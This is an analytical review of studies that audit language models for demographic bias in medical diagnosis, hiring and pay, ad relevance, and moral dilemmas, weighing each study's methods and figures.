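*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels have more influence on borderline cases, using 1,152 vignettes. Half described clear anorexia nervosa, with details such as counting every calorie and fearing weight gain despite medical warnings. The other half were ambiguous. One patient, for example, had lost weight and withdrawn from other people after a stressful event, but denied being preoccupied with food. A short introduction gave the patient's gender, race, age, income, English proficiency and place of residence. Ten models from five developers each had to name a single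 diagnosis.

The models diagnosed anorexia in nearly 100% of the clear cases, so the label made almost no difference there. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed depression in 24.8% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine patients. All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in White patients. They diagnosed anorexia in 25.4% of White patients, 15.6% of Black patients, 7.4% of Latine patients and 46.4% of Asian patients in the ambiguous cases.

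McCalla and colleagues describe Black patients as "over 6 times more likely" to receive a depression diagnosis, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), not of probabilities. The share of patients diagnosed was two and a half times as high for Black patients, 62% compared with 24.8%, which is still a very large gap.

Low-income patients received fewer anorexia diagnoses than high-income patients (20.1% compared with 27.2%) and slightly more depression diagnoses. Women received fewer diagnoses of both conditions than men. Gender and race combined had stronger effects. The models diagnosed anorexia in 7 of 720 answers about Latine men and 99 of 720 about Latine women, although in every other racial group men received the diagnosis more often than women.

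White women received no depression diagnoses in 720 answers, while about half of the answers about White men gave that diagnosis. Such an absolute split is surprising in ten models that otherwise agreed only moderately. McCalla and colleagues report that the clinical text was identical within each matched pair, but any stray difference could produce the same pattern, so this result is worth checking against the vignettes they published.

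The experiment can't show which patients received the wrong diagnosis, since depression is a reasonable answer to many of the ambiguous cases. Requiring a single diagnosis probably also enlarged the gaps, because a model that rated depression and anorexia about equally likely could not list both. Most of the models were already old when the results appeared.

### A mostly null result in radiology

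*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on cases with known answers. The researchers took 286 diagnostic puzzles from the journal *Radiology*, left out diseases much more common in one sex, and wrote eight versions of each puzzle, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed each version three times, from either the images or a written description of them, under three kinds of instruction.

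Horiuchi and colleagues' figures give little support for their conclusion that the models are biased. Of their 288 comparisons between groups, 14 were significant at the 5% level, which is about as many as chance alone would produce, and they did not correct for the number of comparisons. GPT-5 showed no significant differences when it worked from written descriptions, and its accuracy stayed between 80.5% and 82.3% for every group and instruction.

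Accuracy was lower for Black patients in four of the ten significant racial comparisons. This could suggest a consistent disadvantage, but the comparisons overlap, so the four results may reflect fewer than four independent findings. If a model happens to do badly on one group, that group can have lower accuracy than several others at once.

The same problem weakens the finding about prompts. A basic instruction produced ten significant differences, and asking for step-by-step reasoning produced none. This suggests that the instruction may matter, but Horiuchi and colleagues did not test whether the size of the gaps differed between the two instructions.

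A model can also be equally accurate on both versions of a case and still make different decisions. For example, it might miss a tumour in both but call it an infection in one and an old injury in the other. The radiology results are therefore good evidence against a large gap in correct diagnoses, but they don't show whether the label affects which mistakes a model makes.

### Income, insurance and assumed risk

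Studies in the United States tend to focus on race. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether three Chinese models (Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan) made different decisions when the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income or health insurance changed. They wrote 32 versions of each of 19 published cases and ran every version 25 times on each model.

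Insurance had the most consistent effect. The models recommended sending uninsured patients to another facility 4.5 percentage points more often than insured ones, and the difference was significant in 16 of the 19 cases. Most of the difference came from Qwen. Liu and colleagues interpret these referrals as a possible refusal to treat people who may be unable to pay. The gaps for ethnic minorities and low-income patients were much smaller, at 1.1 and 0.8 points.

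The models showed no significant differences in recommendations for advanced imaging. In diagnosis, changing the patient's background altered how highly the models ranked the experts' preferred answer in 11 of the 19 cases, but no group consistently received worse diagnoses. Some effects were very large. In a case of panic attacks, Qwen included the preferred diagnosis among its top three in 98.3% of answers about patients with only primary schooling and 30.8% of those about university graduates.

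In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models which of two ten-year-olds had the higher risk of obesity. The children differed in one trait, and the researchers stated that all other conditions were equal. The questions covered six topics, including diet, sleep and family history. When the trait was income and both children had a risk factor such as a poor diet, the models chose the low-income child in 40 of 42 decisions and never chose the high-income child.

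In the same set of questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 chose the Black child over the White child on all six topics, and four other models did so on four or five of them. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.3 Instant, judged the two equal every time. The models differed in their choices between Asian and White children and between urban and rural children.

Obesity is more common among Black and low-income children in the United States, so these answers partly reflect real statistics. But the prompt held everything else equal, including diet and exercise, which might explain the statistics. ChatGPT's answer fits that condition more closely, although it may also come from a tendency to avoid racial comparisons. The question measures a stereotypical association, since no child receives or loses care. A model that names the low-income child might still give both families the same advice if asked about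 each one separately.

### Portrayals and indirect cues

Researchers have also asked models to invent patients, which shows how a model portrays a disease. In a 2024 study cited by Lee and colleagues, Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. It made the patient Black 97% of the time and a Black woman 81% of the time. A medical student who learned from such cases might be slow to suspect the disease in anyone else.

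Liu and colleagues repeated this kind of test with the Chinese models, and each was skewed differently. Among the patients Ernie generated with high blood pressure, 79.2% were men, compared with 42.4% in national data. Baichuan produced no patients from ethnic minorities for any of the three diseases tested, while Qwen produced about twice the true share of minority patients for high blood pressure.

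Auditing the patients a model invents can't replace auditing its decisions, because a distorted portrayal did not predict a biased decision. Ernie exaggerated the share of men among the patients it invented more than the other two models did, but changing a patient's background altered Ernie's ranking of the preferred diagnosis in only 5 of 19 cases, compared with 11 for each of the others.

Most of these audits state the patient's group outright, but real records often reveal it indirectly. McCalla and colleagues cite a psychiatric study in which models proposed worse treatment plans when the patient's race was stated or implied. The diagnoses changed less than the treatment plans, so an audit of diagnoses alone would have missed most of the problem. Dialect can also indicate a patient's group, and Lee and colleagues cite research that found bias against speakers of African American English.

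A patient's writing style can also change a model's advice, even when it doesn't reveal the patient's demographic group. In Yang and colleagues' reanalysis, style seldom changed the advice more than an ordinary paraphrase did, but the effect can still be harmful. If people from one group more often write in a style that leads a model to recommend less care, they will receive less care even if the model never infers their group.

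Clinicians' wording raises a similar problem. One note may say that a patient "has" severe pain, and another that the patient "claims" to have it. If clinicians write the second kind more often about some groups, their doubts could influence a model even when the notes don't mention race or sex. A standard counterfactual audit can't detect this, because it changes the patient's label and leaves the rest of the note the same. To test for it, an auditor would have to vary the wording while keeping the patient's symptoms and identity fixed.

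### Comparison with clinicians

Several of these studies compare the models with people, but they don't all compare the same things. The two doctors in the preprint by Omar and colleagues judged whether patients needed a mental health assessment. Their answers suggest that the models recommended too many assessments, but don't show whether doctors in a busy emergency department would also treat an unhoused patient differently. The preprint cites research suggesting that clinicians do refer unhoused and LGBTQIA+ patients disproportionately for mental health care.

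The eating disorder results match some known human biases and contradict others. According to the research McCalla and colleagues review, clinicians tend to think of anorexia as an illness of affluent White girls and so overlook it in men, minorities and poorer patients. The models also diagnosed it less often in Black, Latine and low-income patients, but more often in Asian patients than in White patients, and more often in men than in women. Clinicians diagnose depression more readily in women, while the models diagnosed it more readily in men. Models that simply copied clinicians' habits would not produce this combination.

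The comparison for pain treatment is also mixed. In two of Liu and colleagues' cases, the Chinese models agreed more strongly with pain treatment for men than for women, by less than 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Young and Matthews cite a gap in the same direction in opioid treatment among emergency patients, but they found no important difference in pain ratings from the models they tested.

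A model can also treat demographic groups equally but poorly. o3-mini showed no demographic gap in triage, but when Lee and colleagues ran it on a larger set of hospital records, it rated 43.4% of patients as less urgent than the triage nurse had. The nurses may have misjudged some of these patients, but a hospital that chose o3-mini for its fairness would still need to check whether it was leaving sick patients in every group waiting.

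### Which patterns recur

The most consistent finding is that patient labels affect models' decisions more when the clinical evidence is ambiguous. McCalla and colleagues found this in all ten models they tested, and Tessler and colleagues found that clearer diagnostic information reduced the gaps in a different set of 12 models. Hospitals could act on this by giving a model fuller information, but emergency staff often have to decide before they have it.

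Mental health recommendations also vary strongly with the patient's housing, sexuality and gender identity, but the direction of the effect depends on the complaint. The effect of income also varies. Models recommended fewer tests for low-income patients in the emergency cases but more brain scans for those with dizziness, while the Chinese models recommended advanced imaging equally often for rich and poor patients.

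The effects of race and sex vary the most by model and task. Several models gave Black patients or women higher priority in triage, while o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no effect. These gaps have not reliably disappeared in newer models. GPT-5 showed no significant differences when it diagnosed from written radiology findings, but the later GPT-5.4-mini showed a large gap between the man and the woman in Wong's headache case.

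## Hiring, lending and similar decisions

Researchers who test language models as recruiters have found bias in both directions. In many audits, commercial models favored women, and in some they favored Black applicants, the opposite of what Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers. In other audits, models favored men or White applicants, and in a few, the favored group changed with the occupation.

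### Audits from 2023 and 2024

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision about a person, including hiring and credit. It was more likely to decide in favour of women, non-binary people and non-White people, and less likely to decide in favour of people over 60. The racial gaps were much larger when the prompt stated the person's race than when the model had to infer it from a name. With names alone, the advantage for Black people was not statistically significant.

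The researchers intended "yes" to be the good outcome in every scenario, but human raters checked only 29 of the 70. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies two in which "no" is better for the person, such as whether to suspend someone's account permanently. Two reversed questions could not have produced the overall pattern, but a few more would have been useful. When "yes" is nearly always the good outcome, an audit can't distinguish a model that favours a group from one that is just more likely to answer "yes" about it.

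In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) had five models write emails telling job applicants whether they had been accepted. The prompt gave the applicant's first name but not the outcome, so the model had to decide whether to accept them. They used 300 names associated with White, Black and Hispanic men and women, and collected more than two million emails. The gap in acceptance rates between the most and least accepted groups ranged from 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. They concluded that models tend to favour White applicants and treat Hispanic men worst.

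Their figures support the conclusion about Hispanic men better than the one about White applicants. In the seven job settings tested on all five models, Hispanic men had the lowest acceptance rate in three models. Black women had the highest rate in three models, and White men had it in none. White names did clearly better than Hispanic names in only two models, the smaller versions of Llama 2. In the other three, the average rates for White and Hispanic names were within 0.2 points of each other.

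The gap between men and women could also reverse when the prompt described the applicant's qualifications differently. Mistral 7B accepted 77.3% of White women and 76.5% of White men when the prompt didn't mention qualifications, but 42.9% of White women and 52.8% of White men when it described them as somewhat qualified. It accepted at least 98% of every group when they were described as highly qualified and less than 1% when they were described as unqualified, so the name could make almost no difference in those cases.

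In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 scored about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, or about 35% of applicants, the hiring rate would be 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women than for White men, 1.4 points higher for White women and 1.4 points lower for Black men.

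GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so the small differences in average score probably come from a few applicants who moved by a full five points. Anyone who moves from 80 to 75 loses the job, which is how such small differences can have large effects on hiring.

Gaebler and colleagues found a different racial pattern in their audit of teaching applications. The eight models they tested generally scored Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White applicants, and women higher than men. The racial differences were smaller in the two Mistral models.

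### Anti-bias instructions in realistic prompts

An employer can try to reduce these gaps by telling the model to ignore race and gender. This worked in simple prompts for Tamkin and colleagues, and again in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names, and asked whether to interview each applicant. They tried four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed list of fairness principles. Averaged across these instructions, the gaps were about two percentage points or less.

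The instructions stopped working when Karvonen and Marks added information that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in the experiments was about 12 points, or up to 15 with particular instructions. Every gap favoured Black applicants over White applicants or women over men, and the gender gaps were generally smaller.

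When the three commercial models had to reason before answering, the gap in the Meta prompt disappeared. It returned when Karvonen and Marks also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under that rule, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, which makes the comparison less direct for Claude.

Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the bias. In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rates were 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female applicants. Karvonen and Marks examined its reasoning for the 63 résumés where changing the demographic label changed the decision, and found no mention of race or gender.

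It's unclear why the added details had this effect. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was the cause, but gaps of a similar size remained after they deleted it. A stricter hiring standard could put more applicants on the borderline, where a small preference can decide the outcome. This would fit Mistral 7B's results for "somewhat qualified" applicants, but it wouldn't explain why the gaps favour Black applicants and women. The anti-bias instructions might even contribute to the favouritism, and these comparisons can't rule that out because every prompt contained one.

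Removing names doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks added a college alumni group to anonymous résumés, and the models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college can also signal prestige or location, but the gap shrank when they altered the models' internal representation of race, so race probably explains at least part of it.

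In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested both remedies in Japanese. They gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names, and asked for scores from 1 to 10. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Instructing the models to disregard name and gender reduced the gap by only about 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. Llama 3.3 70B had a significant gap only after the instruction.

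Removing the names almost eliminated the gap, but the design guaranteed this result because the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name. Real applications can still reveal gender without a name, as Gaebler and colleagues found. GPT-4o also refused to answer 42% of the prompts in which a placeholder replaced the name.

The Japanese setting was also partly artificial, because Claude had converted the résumés from American ones collected for an earlier audit, *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). According to Hoffstedde and colleagues, seven of the ten models in that audit were biased against men in at least one industry. The Japanese results therefore show that the preference for women persists in another language and résumé format, though it may not persist with real Japanese careers.

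### Hiring and pay

A model can be more willing to hire women and still offer them less money. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) asked seven models three separate questions about each of 120 résumés: how qualified the applicant was, whether to hire them, and what to pay them. Across all the models, a woman was about 14% more likely to be hired than a man with the same résumé. Most models also rated women as more qualified, but every model except GPT-4 and Gemini tended to propose lower pay for women.

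Gerszberg and colleagues found that the pay gaps were mostly small. In the most extreme case, Mistral offered women in consulting 89 cents for every dollar it offered men, even though the prompt included an instruction to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion. Across all industries combined, the gap was less than three cents. The models are also old, since the paper is based on a 2024 master's thesis that tested Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and others from that period.

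The models answered each question independently, so they were not lowering women's pay to make up for hiring more of them. The pay question also assumed that the employer already wanted to hire the applicant. An audit of hiring alone would have found that the models favoured women and missed that they offered women lower pay.

Gerszberg and colleagues found that neither the diversity statement nor a request for reasons reliably reduced bias. However, they measured bias as one minus a p-value, which depends on the number of answers as well as the size of the gap, so it can't show how much a prompt helped. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire an applicant.

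### Averages that hide opposite gaps

*Automating inequality?* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2026) suggests that some audits find little bias because they average over too many occupations. In this experiment, researchers at Bocconi University used six models to generate 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). They then measured gender gaps in screening scores and suggested pay. The average gap in screening scores was close to zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and had an advantage in some female-dominated ones.

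In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, gives some of the effect sizes. The gap in scores was about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. In occupations where women are less than 10% of workers, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening. The average gap in recommended pay was 1.6%, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000, much smaller than the real gender pay gap.

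Carrasco Farré thinks the opposite gaps explain why earlier audits contradicted one another. Suppose a model puts women at a five-point disadvantage in every male-dominated occupation and gives them a five-point advantage in every female-dominated one. An audit with equal numbers of each would find an average gap of zero. If 70 of its 100 occupations were male-dominated, it would find a two-point bias against women, and if 70 were female-dominated, a two-point bias in their favour. Audits of the same model could therefore disagree even if each was accurate for the occupations it covered.

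A model whose gender bias averages zero across occupations can still harm individual applicants. A woman it rejects for an electrician's job doesn't benefit from the advantage she would have had as a nurse. If widely used, such a model would tend to keep men and women in the occupations where they already predominate.

The Bocconi experiment also shows how one model's writing could affect another model's decision. A classifier could still identify the assigned gender 81% of the time after the researchers removed direct references to gender from the generated résumés. An applicant who uses a model to write a résumé might therefore reveal their gender through details or wording the model supplied. Bot Mutiny reports that giving the model more specific information about education and experience reduced some of the gender differences in content.

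Instructions to be neutral removed little of the bias. Carrasco Farré reports that an instruction to favour women overcorrected badly, changing scores by more than 20%. Employers therefore can't assume a stronger instruction will produce a fairer result.

Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a similar reversal in an audit of more than 14,000 synthetic Mexican CVs. They changed only the applicant's name and stated gender. Women's CVs scored higher under a man's name for traditionally male jobs such as truck driver, while men's CVs scored higher under a woman's name for nursing and primary school teaching.

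Comparing applicants only by race can also hide opposite racial gaps among men and women. In the GPT-3.5 audit by An, Huang and colleagues, Black applicants overall scored only 0.07 points lower than White applicants, which was not significant at the 5% level. But Black men scored 0.30 points lower than White men, while Black women scored 0.16 points higher than White women.

The same thing happens in real hiring data. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes a study of 4 million applications that one vendor's screening tool assessed for 150 employers. The researchers applied a US employment regulators' rule that flags a job if one group's recommendation rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. They found no adverse impact when they pooled all the jobs, but when they checked each job separately, 26% of Black applicants and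 15% of Asian applicants had applied for at least one job that the rule flagged for their group.

Differences in qualifications could account for some of the gaps, because this was not a counterfactual audit. The vendor's tool also may not use a language model. But the study shows that pooling can hide large differences in practice, and the same could happen in an audit of a language model.

### Advertising for jobs, housing and credit

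There is much less evidence on housing and credit than on hiring. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, examined a step that comes before an employer's or lender's decision, in which a model judges whether an advertisement is relevant to someone's search. A biased judgment could keep people from seeing an advertisement for a job or loan, even if the employer or lender would have treated them fairly.

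The Microsoft researchers wrote searches such as "Jobs for female" and "Jobs for male" and paired each with the same real advertisement. GPT-4o labelled each pair ten times as good, fair or bad. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, which the researchers had fine-tuned on 700,000 advertising examples, gave each pair a single probability of being relevant. The table shows which group's search received the more favourable judgment.

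| Advertisement | Groups compared | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering jobs | Men and women | Men | Men (0.87 and 0.27) |
| Nursing jobs | Men and women | Women | Women (0.87 and 0.25) |
| Loans up to $100,000 | Men and women | Men | Women (0.93 and 0.89) |
| Engineering jobs | Black and White people | Black people | White people (0.58 and 0.40) |
| Luxury housing | Black and White people | Black people | White people (0.63 and 0.54) |
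| Low-cost housing | Black and White people | Black people, with fewer "bad" labels | Black people (0.82 and 0.61) |

GPT-4o and Qwen both matched men with engineering and women with nursing, but they differed on loans and on race. Qwen mostly followed a stereotype, rating cheap housing as more relevant for Black people and expensive housing as more relevant for White people. GPT-4o gave fewer "bad" labels to searches for Black people than to searches for White people, whatever the advertisement. It may have been reacting to the request itself, since a search for "jobs for White people" sounds discriminatory, but Wang, Xu and colleagues did not test this.

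These results indicate possible problems but can't show how common they are. Wang, Xu and colleagues selected GPT-4o cases with large differences and altered the published figures to protect confidential information. Rewording the description of a group could also affect the relevance score as much as changing the group. Qwen gave the engineering advertisement a relevance of 0.37 for "young adults" and 0.89 for "people aged 22 to 35". People rarely state their race or gender in a search, so the audit is weak evidence about ordinary searches.

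### Why the audits disagree

Differences between model generations explain only some of the disagreement. Three of the 2024 audits tested GPT-3.5 and found three different racial patterns. The model gave Black men lower scores than White men on the entry-level résumés, accepted the two groups at nearly equal rates in the emails, and generally scored Black applicants higher than White applicants for the teaching jobs. The researchers may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but the tasks also differed greatly.

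Two differences between the tasks don't explain the conflict. The teaching applications included interview transcripts, but Gaebler and colleagues found similar gaps when they gave GPT-3.5 only the résumés. The pattern also persisted when they replaced the racially diverse Texas school district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. The type of job, the content of the résumés and the scoring instructions remain possible causes, but nobody has varied these one at a time.

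Newer commercial models seem to prefer women fairly consistently, at least when researchers average over jobs. In the Japanese audit, the gap was significant in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. But Claude 2 already favoured women in 2023. Hoffstedde and colleagues suggest that post-training may contribute through overcorrection, but they couldn't test this because their audit included no base models.

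The choice between names and explicit labels affects the size of the gap more clearly than its direction. Claude 2's racial gaps shrank but didn't reverse when names replaced stated race. Gerszberg and colleagues found that Mistral and the smallest Llama 2 model produced pay gaps between men and women that were about twice as large with pronouns as with gendered names. In the Bocconi experiment, names and explicit statements sometimes produced different patterns. Names can still have large effects, as they did in Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts.

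Making a model choose between two applicants can magnify a slight preference, but it doesn't determine which group benefits. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and swapped the names to control for differences between the CVs. All 22 models chose women more often. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, asked several medium-sized open models to choose between an equally qualified man and woman to interview for each of 332,044 real job postings. Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs.

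The choice of models and the information in the prompts could both explain this difference. Rozado included leading commercial models and gave them full CVs, while Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi tested only open models and asked about a man and a woman described as equally qualified. With less information about the applicants, a model may rely more on associations between gender and the job. This would fit Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's finding that women got fewer callbacks in male-dominated occupations.

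Models can also screen applicants by retrieving the résumés that best match a job description. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) found that some retrieval systems discriminated by race and gender, and that Black men fared worst. Retrieving résumés is a different task from asking an assistant for a hiring decision, so these results don't contradict the audits in which assistants favoured Black applicants.

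Occupation is the best-supported cause of reversals, but it didn't reverse the gap in every audit. Hoffstedde and colleagues found a preference for women in all four roles they tested, including doctor and finance manager. An, Huang and colleagues divided 20 jobs into those with more women and those with fewer, and GPT-3.5 scored women higher in both groups.

These results are compatible with the Bocconi findings if the gap reverses only in the most segregated jobs. Splitting occupations into two halves could hide a few in which the model prefers men, and four roles are too few to rule out such occupations. Alternatively, some models may favour women in every job. To find out, researchers would have to run the same models on the same wide range of occupations with each audit's prompt and answer format.

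Employers can check their own systems without waiting for that experiment. Carrasco Farré recommends auditing each profession separately, since a system can pass on average and still be biased in individual jobs. Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that the audit should also use the employer's full prompt, including the company description and the selection rule, because a shorter prompt could miss most of the gap.

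## Moral dilemmas, blame and the value placed on lives

Moral dilemmas give a model much less information about a person than a list of symptoms or a résumé does. When a model is asked whether it is acceptable to hurt a man, or a woman, to stop a disaster, gender is almost the only detail the prompt gives about the victim. As a result, the model's answers can differ greatly by gender, but it's hard to tell what this means for decisions about real people.

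### Violence to prevent a catastrophe

In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) ran seven experiments on OpenAI models that have since been replaced. The details still matter because later researchers reused the questions.

In three of the experiments, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were asked to suggest a name, age and gender for the writer of each sentence in 20 pairs. The sentences imitated a schoolchild's writing, including spelling mistakes, and most pairs contrasted a stereotype of girls with one of boys, such as a favourite colour of pink or blue. A sentence scored 0 if the model always gave the stereotypical gender and 1 if it always gave the opposite. For GPT-4, the stereotypically female sentences averaged 0.04 and the stereotypically male ones 0.31, so it attributed male-stereotyped sentences to girls much more often than female-stereotyped sentences to boys. The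 other two models showed the same pattern.

The other four experiments were about violence and used only GPT-4, which usually answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Fulgu and Capraro asked 50 times whether it is OK to harass a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, and GPT-4 answered 1 every time. Its answers averaged 3.34 for harassing a man and 3.61 for sacrificing one person of unstated gender.

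They then compared abuse with torture, which is less central to debates about violence against women. They asked each question 20 times. GPT-4 gave abusing a woman a 1 whenever it answered, while abusing a man averaged 4.2. Torture averaged 4.25 for a woman and 4.74 for a man, which was not a statistically significant difference. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.25 to 1.2 points, so there could still be a moderate gap. But the gap for torture was clearly smaller than for abuse.

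Oddly, GPT-4 rated torturing a woman as more acceptable than harassing her. Torturing someone to stop a bomb is a stock example in ethics, unlike harassing someone to stop one, so GPT-4 may have treated the torture question as a thought experiment and the other as a request to condone harassment.

Fulgu and Capraro recognised that these scenarios might seem implausible, so they wrote one in which the violence had a purpose. A bomb disposal expert needs a code that depends on an innocent bystander's stress response, and must kidnap and hurt the bystander to get it. GPT-4's approval averaged 6.40 when a woman attacked a man and 1.75 when a man attacked a woman. The regression results imply averages of 3.85 for a man attacking a man and 3.10 for a woman attacking a woman. GPT-4 approved more of violence by women and less of violence against women, so its ratings differed most between the two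 mixed-sex pairings.

The gap disappeared when GPT-4 ranked the wrongs directly. In 18 of 20 rankings it ranked sacrificing a person as the worst, followed by torture, abuse and harassment, and it never distinguished between male and female victims. Fulgu and Capraro conclude that the bias is implicit, and they attribute it to fine-tuning that emphasised the inclusion of women. The format may also have contributed to the contrast, because a model can easily be consistent when "abuse a man" and "abuse a woman" appear in the same list, but each dilemma included only one of them.

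### The same dilemmas in newer models

Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, repeated two of these tests on ten newer models, nearly all released between April 2025 and June 2026. They asked each question about abuse and torture 50 times. The table shows each model's rating of how acceptable the act was, on the same scale from 1 to 7.

| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
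|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
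| Microsoft Copilot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Six models rated abusing a man as significantly more acceptable than abusing a woman, and none showed the reverse. Five models, including GPT-5.5, also had a significant gap for torture, so GPT-4's apparent exception for torture does not hold in general. The last three models in the table gave the same answer to every question, so they could not show a gap.

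The averages exclude refusals, which followed the same pattern. Claude Fable 5 refused 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman and none of those about abusing a man. If a refusal counts as a kind of rejection, the model's gap is much larger than the 0.27 points in the table. All eight of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals also concerned women.

Some of these answers may depend on the exact wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the top score to three of the four acts and close to the lowest score to the fourth. It looks more like the model was reacting to the phrase "abuse a woman" than weighing harms. Bolzoni and Capraro acknowledge testing only one scenario, in English.

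The test with children's sentences now gives mixed results. GPT-5.5 showed no significant asymmetry. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 still assigned boys' sentences to girls more often than the reverse, although Claude's result was no longer significant without the sentences that stated the writer's gender. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 more often assigned girls' sentences to boys. Qwen3.6 never assigned a boy's sentence to a girl, yet it had the largest gap for abuse. A model can therefore be reluctant to accept harm to women without tending to assign boys' sentences to girls.

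People show part of this pattern too. Bolzoni and Capraro cite experiments by FeldmanHall and colleagues (2016), in which participants were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman. But Capraro and Sippel (2017) found that the gender of the person facing the dilemma did not significantly affect how people judged the choice. GPT-4's leniency towards female attackers is therefore harder to explain as a copy of human judgement.

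### Blame in everyday conflicts

*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more ordinary misconduct. Its benchmark, GAMA-Bench, contains 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator has wronged someone and asks for a judgement. In one, the narrator keeps bees with a partner and has spent the money meant for the bees' winter sugar on something else. Language models wrote the scenarios without genders, and other models checked them for hidden gender cues. The researchers then made two versions of each, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman".

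Ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, replied in their own words. Gemini 3 Pro scored every reply on six measures. About half of these are measures of harshness, such as the number of punitive words or whether the reply puts all the blame on the narrator. The table shows the average difference between replies to men and replies to women across the ten models, separately for conflicts between partners and conflicts in public or at work.

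| Measure | Partners (men minus women) | Public or work (men minus women) |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive words | +3.3 | +1.2 |
| Therapeutic words | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Severity of the problem (1 to 5) | +0.40 | +0.04 |
| Share of reply that empathises with the narrator | −9 points | −4 points |
| Share of reply that instructs or accuses | +14 points | +9 points |
| Full blame on the narrator | +23 points | +6 points |

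All ten models blamed men more often in both kinds of conflict. In conflicts between partners, the gap in full blame ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5 to 37.4 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. The gaps tended to shrink as the misconduct became more serious, much as patient labels mattered less in clear medical cases.

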